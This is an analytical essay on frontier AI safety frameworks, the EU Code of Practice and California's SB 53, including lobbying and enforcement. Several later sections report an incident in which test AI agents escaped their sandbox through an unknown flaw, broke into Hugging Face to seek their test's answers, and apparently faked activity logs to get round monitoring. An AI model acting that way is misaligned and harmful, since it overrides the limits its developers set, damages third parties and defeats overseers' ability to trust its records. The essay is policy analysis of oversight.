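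AI companies are also tempted to let others experiment first, and they compete directly with one another. A developer that tries an expensive safeguard pays for the engineering and annoys some customers, and its rivals then learn for free whether the safeguard was worth having. But a company that moves first may gain a reputation for safety and some influence over later laws, and Anthropic did publish first. However, a company can get both rewards for a document that merely looks impressive. Everyone benefits from an experiment when companies copy a safeguard that it has proven, but the sentences xAI borrowed spread before anyone had shown that they led to good decisions.

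### What could count as a result

Catastrophes are too rare to show which kind of framework works better. Suppose one kind left each company with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a better kind halved that chance. Over ten years, twelve companies would cause 1.2 catastrophes on average under the worse kind and 0.6 under the better one. Chance could easily hide that difference, and collecting enough data to detect it would mean accepting more catastrophes.

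Resistance to jailbreaks is a better candidate for comparing companies because attackers can test it many times without harming anyone. Anthropic's contest between its automated attacks and its paid hackers fairly compared two ways of attacking, but it can't rank Anthropic's filters against OpenAI's or Meta's. For that, the same attackers would have to spend the same time and money on each company's filters and count success in the same way.

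Security is harder to compare because the companies use different standards. Google DeepMind measures its security against RAND's levels. OpenAI and xAI cite SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an accountant checks whether a company's security controls worked as described over several months. Such an audit can expose sloppy practice, but a company can pass it and still be unable to keep out a hostile state. Lawmakers would learn more from simulated break-ins at all the companies, if the companies allowed them and shared the findings at least with a regulator.

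Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem. Meta writes that it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, and xAI chooses whichever benchmarks it considers effective at the time. This flexibility is sensible when tests become obsolete within months, but it means that scores from different companies, or from the same company in different years, measure different things. Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, for its higher biological threshold, compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if neither company made a mistake.

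Predictions avoid some of these problems, because a company can be wrong about its own model whatever test it uses. Meta already forecasts a new model's abilities by comparing it with similar models. OpenAI said that Astra might reach the Critical level, and later concluded that it had. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" that it would match its paid hackers on time, and later judged that it had. If companies published such forecasts with probabilities, outsiders could check over several years whose judgment deserved trust. At present, the companies mostly choose what to predict and judge the results themselves.

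Cost is the simplest to measure and would be very useful to lawmakers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. That figure is more informative than Anthropic's assurance that its filters came at "reasonable costs", but it would be much more useful alongside the same figure from other companies and some measure of how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches.

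Published ratings don't fill these gaps. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute chose indicators, collected evidence on each company and graded the companies with the help of an independent review panel. Such grades can shame a company that discloses little, and they save lawmakers much reading. But they measure how well a company's practices match what the graders consider good practice. If the graders are wrong about which safeguards work, a company can earn a high grade for ineffective ones. METR's comparison has a related limit. METR proposed the original design, published a model text and offers to support companies exploring their own policies, so although it knows the subject better than almost anyone, it is not well placed to notice a flaw in assumptions it shares with the companies.

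### Learning without a controlled trial

The frameworks don't meet the standard of a controlled trial. Their designs are too alike, the companies change them before results arrive, and there is no common measure for comparing them. Defenders can fairly reply that people learn a lot without controlled trials. Engineers, for example, can trace a single bridge collapse to a bad joint and change the design.

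Frameworks have produced lessons of this kind. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to rush, and it could learn this without a comparison to another company. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. A single break-in is enough to disprove the claim that the existing controls would contain the agents. Microsoft also expects to learn in this way, and plans for significant revisions to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) as testing and risk management improve.

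This defence works well for failures with a visible cause but badly for successes. If a year passes without a biological attack, the filters may have stopped one, or nobody may have tried. A single case also rarely shows which remedy is best. After a break-in, a company might add monitoring, isolate its test computers or give its agents fewer permissions, and it will probably do all three at once. A lawmaker can then see that the old arrangement was inadequate, but not which of the new measures the law should require.

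Case-by-case learning also depends on companies admitting their failures. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If another company had the same gap and kept quiet, its public record would look better than Anthropic's.

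## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union gave safety frameworks legal weight in July 2025, two months before California did. It also created an office that receives every participating company's test results; the voluntary frameworks had no such office.

### Broad duties and an optional way to meet them

The EU's 2024 AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, puts four duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives almost no detail about how companies should do this.

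The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that following the Code adequately shows compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but the four duties apply whether or not a company signs. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way.

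The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. In the meantime the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept to the timetable for general-purpose models, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

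Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 as enforcement began. The chairs who drafted the chapter had wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, according to their statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text. They also urged the Commission to recruit as aggressively as Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than is usual in government.

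### From if-then to ten commitments

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, and nine of them were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter. The experts started in October 2024 and had received nearly 430 submissions when they released the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that November. According to the European Commission, around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and in separate workshops for AI companies. The final text came ten weeks after the Act's deadline of May 1, 2025.

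In the first draft, the chairs proposed "if-then" requirements, which METR and Karnofsky had been promoting for a year, to keep the rules proportionate. They added performance indicators to show whether a company had complied, but the final Code omits these and has ten commitments broken down into measures. A company must therefore answer a fixed set of questions about its models, but it writes most of the answers itself.

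Nearly every main element of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a clear voluntary precedent.

| Element | Voluntary practice before July 2025 | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Framework document | Anthropic published one in 2023, and the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set thresholds and explain how they would stay below them | Write a "state-of-the-art" framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and reassess it at least every 12 months |
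| Risk tiers | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's scores from low to critical, Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Acceptance criteria | OpenAI barred deployment of models that still scored above medium after safeguards | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
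| Safeguards | Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests | Use "appropriate" safeguards that withstand attacks, with no single technique compulsory |
| Security goal | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights | Name the attackers the company defends against, including insiders and well-equipped criminal groups |
| Model report | System cards describing tests and safeguards | Report to the AI Office before release, and normally every six months for the most capable models |

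The company still chooses the risk tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable. Campos complained in 2023 that companies never stated the probability of harm. The Code requires them to estimate both probability and severity, but a label such as "moderate" is enough, so his complaint largely stands.

The model report is a bigger advance, because in it a company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Each company still picks its own tests, but it must report all relevant results and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. In its framework, the company must also estimate when a model will reach the next tier, and the AI Office could check those estimates later.

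### How close the Code is to company practice

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative systematically compared several companies' public frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures. According to CSIS, they found a great deal of alignment. They concluded that the world's emerging rules for frontier AI were meaningfully coherent.

This kind of comparison shows how much companies' published commitments overlap with the Code, but not whether the companies keep those commitments or who copied whom. The Oxford group was also connected to the text it was assessing, since Marta Ziosi, one of the Code's vice-chairs, works at the same initiative, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

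The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) similarly compares the Code's measures with the frameworks of five companies, but the frameworks' dates complicate the comparison. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions predate the final Code. Meta's is dated four days after it, and xAI's and Google DeepMind's came later still, when both companies could already read the Code.

Agreement with the Code is also an undemanding standard if the practices themselves are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a stricter one, scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. In a similar rating by the nonprofit SaferAI, which CSIS cites, the best company scored 34 percent.

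### Where the Code goes further

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks. Three were already common in company frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

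Whether manipulation should be on the compulsory list of risks was contentious. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued for making it optional. It reasoned that manipulation depends mostly on how somebody builds a model into a product, so testing the model alone reveals little, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The first point is serious. Testers can measure whether a model persuades people in an experiment, but that is far from measuring its effect on an election. The chairs kept manipulation on the list anyway, so companies must define measurable tiers for it even though nobody measures it well.

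The security rules are stricter than Anthropic's were at the time, because they make no exception for sophisticated insiders. The Code's examples of insiders include senior researchers and a model that tries to copy its own weights. Signatories must assume that outside attackers are as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. But the measures listed against insiders, which include background checks, staff training and isolating models from other systems, are less demanding than the goal.

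Signatories also agree to report a model's involvement in serious incidents within set deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. CSIS notes that incident reporting is common in the laws and bills it compared but not necessarily in voluntary texts such as the Seoul commitments. The position paper recommended that companies report only confirmed incidents, not near misses. The final text is partly in line with this, since an incident report must include near misses only if they form a pattern connected to the incident. However, a near miss can also oblige a company to reassess its framework or update its model report.

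The deadlines soon became politically relevant. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. That doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the five days run from when a company learns of its model's involvement. But a regulator that depends on prompt reports has a problem if it learns of an incident only when the public does.

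### The fight over outside evaluators

Third-party evaluation, meaning tests by a body independent of the developer, was the most disputed requirement. The first draft included a measure on independent expert assessment. The third draft, from March 2025, required companies to obtain outside assessment before release unless they qualified for an exemption.

Civil society groups disagreed about whether this was progress. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft as a whole was much weaker than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought the draft had weakened the requirement for outside assessment, and objected that companies could avoid it by citing their own expertise or a "similarly safe" model.

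The position paper in the German register, by contrast, argued that compulsory outside testing went beyond the law, because the Act explicitly allows either internal or external testing. It also argued that qualified evaluators were scarce and that there were no settled standards for judging them, so companies would use limited safety resources on tests of doubtful value. It proposed that the Code encourage outside evaluation rather than require it, and only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and suitable evaluators were available.

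Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The chairs kept the requirement for outside model evaluations in the final text, with two exemptions. A company's own expertise no longer excuses it from these evaluations, but can still excuse it from outside security reviews.

A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an older "reference" model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to expect greater danger. The reference can be a model released before the Code existed, even if no outsider ever tested it. The exemption doesn't cover models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. It mainly spares companies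 from retesting smaller and cheaper models.

The other exemption covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and use its model report to justify the omission. This addresses the industry's concern that evaluators are scarce while keeping the rule. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that companies can find competent outside evaluators, though perhaps not enough for every developer.

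The legal objection was stronger. The chairs could ask for more than the Act requires only because companies were free not to sign, but a company that refuses gives up a simpler way of proving that it complies.

### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed by the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

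Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta is still subject to the Act. If the AI Office publishes how it judged Meta's alternative, outsiders could compare two ways of meeting the same duties.

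A signature is weak evidence of compliance. xAI's current framework has no capability threshold for biological weapons, although the chapter xAI signed requires measurable tiers for that risk. Companies are allowed to publish only a summary and send the full text to the AI Office, so the tiers may exist in the full text, which only the Office can check.

### Borrowing, shared authors and common causes

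Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's. GovAI published their post, and they thank Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the Code who comes from GovAI, for his comments. These ties put them in a good position to know, but also mean they aren't independent sources.

CSIS argues that company policies, American bills and the European Code evolved together between late 2023 and 2025 because the same people worked on all of them, rather than one side simply borrowing from the other. Bengio supported a Californian AI safety bill and began work on the Code shortly after the governor vetoed it. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter, co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after the veto. Many of the same civil society groups, some with the same funders, took part on both continents, and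 the same handful of companies commented everywhere.

This explains a lot, but it understates how early the companies acted. CSIS names President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. Anthropic had published its policy a month earlier, and companies had been using if-then commitments for more than a year when the Code's chairs proposed them. Shared authors can explain how the idea spread, most likely from METR and the companies to Brussels.

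Other parts of the Code have different origins. Incident reporting and cybersecurity come from the Act itself. The Code also expects the executive who monitors risk not to run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) connects these rules on responsibility to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Where a company framework contains a similar rule, both it and the Code may have copied banks or airlines.

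The Code therefore used company frameworks as a template, but it is harder to show that its drafters learned from companies' experience with them. The strongest possible example is testing, where Anthropic had already given up its fixed safety margin and three-month interval. The Code requires a safety margin without giving a number, and lets companies choose and justify the points at which they run lighter tests. The drafters may have learned this from Anthropic's changelog, or they may simply have wanted flexible rules, as the chairs' stated principles in the first draft were proportionality and adaptability. In the dispute over outside evaluators, the position paper relied on the wording of the Act and the immaturity of the science, and cited no company's results.

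Company practice can still change what the Code requires. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time, so a safeguard that spreads through the industry can become part of the standard without an amendment. Frameworks and model evaluations must meet the higher "state of the art" standard, which limits the damage if developers all lower their standards together.

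Since 2025 the Code has also influenced companies' own frameworks. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The framework it wrote for legal purposes covers exactly the Code's four risks, and so does xAI's. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new Risk Reports broadly match what the Code expects in a model report. Lawmakers therefore can't conclude that companies using the same risk categories chose them independently.

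## California: from a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI in two years. The first, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second, SB 53, lets developers decide how safe their models must be, but requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), and New York later adopted much of the law's text.

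### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised SB 1047. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed safety protocols, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable serious harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for the audits. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

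Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, but under their own frameworks they decided which models those were. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued them over that decision.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

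Newsom's first objection applies at least as well to the law he signed a year later. SB 53 covers only models above a very high threshold of computing power, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed this out to the Assembly in September 2025. Newsom's stated reasons therefore don't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. A more obvious difference is that SB 53 demands much less of developers.

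### What the experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on June 17, 2025. Without endorsing any particular bill, the report recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also called for independent assessment, because developers alone can't fully understand a new technology's risks.

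The group drew much of its argument from other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies had privately predicted harm from their products long before governments acted. These cases support compulsory disclosure because the companies hid what they already knew, which is a different reason from the one in the testbed argument.

The group also quoted warnings that AI companies had published while applying their own frameworks. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited both warnings when Wiener agreed to add capability thresholds to SB 53, which until then had focused on testing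 procedures and safeguards. The committee reasoned that thresholds show how a developer judges risk and let outsiders check the developer's report by testing the model themselves against the same thresholds.

This is the clearest case in California of lawmakers changing a provision because they had seen frameworks in use. But the committee took the companies' warnings as proof that thresholds were informative. It didn't ask how reliably a company could tell that a model had crossed a threshold, which has since proved the hard part for Anthropic.

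### The ten items

Section 22757.12 of the act lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. The table compares the act with the company practices described earlier. The text of the act is from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. METR made its counts in December 2025, after Newsom had signed the act, so they show how much the act and the frameworks overlap but not which came first.

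| What the framework must address | Company frameworks | Copied or new |
|---|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | Campos criticised early frameworks for not starting from existing standards | Largely new |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Nine of twelve had them | Copied |
| Safeguards based on the results of those assessments | All twelve planned safeguards for deployment | Copied |
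| Reviewing risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | OpenAI tied release to a risk score in 2023 | Copied for release, less common for internal use |
| Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Companies differ widely | Partly copied |
| Updating the framework | All twelve had a procedure | Copied |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Eleven of twelve planned to | Copied |
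| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Reporting of incidents is less common in voluntary texts than in laws, according to CSIS | Largely new |
| Internal governance | All twelve had accountability provisions | Copied |
| Risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight | Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy and automated research covered part of this | Partly new |

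Some of this overlap has other origins. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, traced the provisions on internal use and cybersecurity to the working group's report, and others to a Stanford transparency index.

The main thing missing from the act is a duty to stop. Most of the companies in METR's comparison said when they would halt development, but the act doesn't require a framework to cover this. The July version came closer to an if-then commitment, because it would have required a developer to state what it would do when a model reached each threshold. The signed text requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, so a framework could comply without firmly promising any response when a model crosses a threshold.

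The act sets a lower threshold for catastrophic harm than the first company policy, published by Anthropic in 2023. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy described harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The act covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. Unlike the European Code, it doesn't cover large-scale manipulation.

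The legislature explained in finding (l) why it was turning a voluntary practice into law. It called creating and publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The committee had made a similar observation about model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. These varied so much in detail that some models could look safer than others merely because their developers described them differently. California therefore learned mostly about how companies report during the voluntary period, and very little about which safeguards work.

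### Making a company keep its own promises

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework. The July text lacked the words "comply with," and adding them was one of the few late changes that made the bill stricter. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

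SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety promises enforceable without dictating their content. Before 2026, a company that ignored its published policy mainly risked embarrassment. It can now face a penalty, but it still chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The committee said the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

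The drawback is that a precise promise now creates more legal risk than a vague one. A company that stops testing a model after ten days has broken the law if it committed to two weeks, but probably hasn't if it committed to "appropriate" testing. The fine is small for a large developer, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for one that only just passes the $500 million mark. But a finding that a company broke a safety law could hurt it much more by damaging its reputation, so its lawyers will favor vague wording. xAI's removal of the numerical thresholds from its framework in June 2026 is consistent with this incentive, although the company gave no reason.

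Supporters emphasised how little the bill would change. The Secure AI Project told the Assembly that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the September list of supporters, wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other companies already did, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that frameworks could help justify regulation in this way. But the argument doesn't help legislators who want to require more than companies already do.

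Anthropic's stated reason for making existing practice compulsory was that, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to stop disclosing, but does much less to prevent it from weakening its safeguards, as long as it announces the change.

### What the amendments removed

SB 53 was considerably stronger in July 2025 than when the legislature passed it in September. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likewise wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". It didn't say which opponent had asked for which change, though the letters it reproduced partly show this.

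The committee itself added a requirement for independent audits in July. It noted that SB 1047, the working group and New York's bill all called for outside checks, and it compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. Industry commenters had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee delayed the requirement until 2030. An auditor would then have reported every year on whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, and on any passages too unclear for the auditor to judge compliance. The requirement had been removed by September. The trade groups did not mention audits in their July letters, but the committee was only then adding them, and no later letter in the analysis contains a request to remove them.

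The committee also introduced the revenue threshold. To spare start-ups, it limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its proposal for a transparency law. The September version raised this to $500 million for the main duties and required only a much shorter transparency report from smaller frontier developers. The public letters don't show who wanted the higher figure. The legislature kept a test based on company size even though the Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed any such test and quoted the working group's own warning against them.

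A company can run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the July text would have required it to publish any assessment of the catastrophic risks this created. Under the signed act, the company sends only a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and the public has no right to see it. The trade groups had complained in July that detailed disclosures would help attackers. In September they still objected, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and worrying that the state might fail to protect them.

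Elsewhere the act's wording closely follows their July letter. They had objected to describing safety measures "in specific detail", and the legislature removed the phrase. They had asked that existing model cards count as transparency reports, and they now do. They had also objected to counting contractors as employees under the new whistleblower protections, and suggested a separate term covering both. The legislature went further and dropped contractors altogether, so outside testers and auditors aren't covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the late changes that narrowed who qualifies. The groups had also argued that the attorney general should not have unchecked power to redefine which developers the law covered. Under the final act, a different department reviews the definitions each year and can only recommend changes.

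The trade groups had also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the act contains no such period. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The act allows something similar only for incident reporting, where the state may accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

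None of these changes was based on evidence from a company that had tried a safeguard and found that it failed. The trade groups' arguments about security, cost and legal certainty were often reasonable. But the groups influenced the text through their opposition to the bill, so the result is better evidence of what could pass in Sacramento than of what reduces risk.

### Separate documents for the law

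Some companies responded to the act by writing a new document. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

Having separate voluntary and legal documents may help companies keep experimenting. If every sentence of the RSP could lead to a penalty, Anthropic would have a strong reason to remove its more ambitious goals. Instead, it can test a new commitment in the voluntary policy and move it to the legal one if it works. But companies don't have to move any commitments, so the law may enforce only the promises that were easiest to keep.

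Publishing a separate document to comply with SB 53 doesn't put a developer's voluntary policy entirely outside the law. The act's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. A regulator could also argue that a voluntary policy meets the act's broad definition of a framework, whatever its title. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 probably wouldn't have broken the act, whether or not its policy counted as a framework, because the act lets a developer drop a promise if it publishes and explains the change.

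### The first accusation and the first break-in

Within six weeks, in February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public accusation. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The dispute was about both the model's autonomy and unclear wording. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, found the possible violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

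The audits that the legislature removed were meant for this sort of disagreement, since auditors would have had to identify unclear passages, but the audits wouldn't have started until 2030. For now, only the attorney general can settle such a dispute by going to court.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI says it informed law enforcement and other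 authorities.

The act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. In July 2025 the definition also included a loss of control that damaged property, and the committee was adding a duty to report when a model first reached one of the developer's thresholds. The final text omits both. The earlier wording might well have covered the break-in.

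The signed text may be less clear than KQED suggests. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a company could easily dispute.

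Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, although he told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong. He is defending his own bills, and a duty to report wouldn't by itself have stopped the models. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI, which had opposed the act, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. By September, state lawmakers were calling it "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law at all (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

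### Enforcement by other means

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued the company on November 16. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate monitoring and then obstructing the state's investigation.

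The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Both laws existed long before any company wrote a safety framework. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that another statute forbids.

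OpenAI's published promises still matter to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. A company that publishes nothing about its safeguards is much harder to accuse of misleading people about them. If the court accepts this argument, OpenAI's assurances will have had legal force without a statute making them binding.

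The complaint also bears on the main defence of SB 53. The act's critics object that nobody independent checks whether a company follows its framework, and that a company can comply with a weak one. Its defenders can answer that a state that doesn't yet know which safeguards work should collect evidence before setting standards. The legislature wrote something like this into its findings, where it referred to a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and to alerting lawmakers to serious risks.

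So far the act has given the public little of that evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents probably fell outside the act's definition, and OpenAI admitted them only after the state had begun to investigate. Even then, Bonta says, OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

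The summaries of internal-use assessments may contain more information. Large developers have had to send them to the Office of Emergency Services since January, and officials, unlike outsiders, could compare them across companies. From January 2027 the Office must also publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't be able to tell which company's safeguards failed, and it will cover only incidents that meet the narrow definition or that someone reports voluntarily.

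## New York and the states that followed

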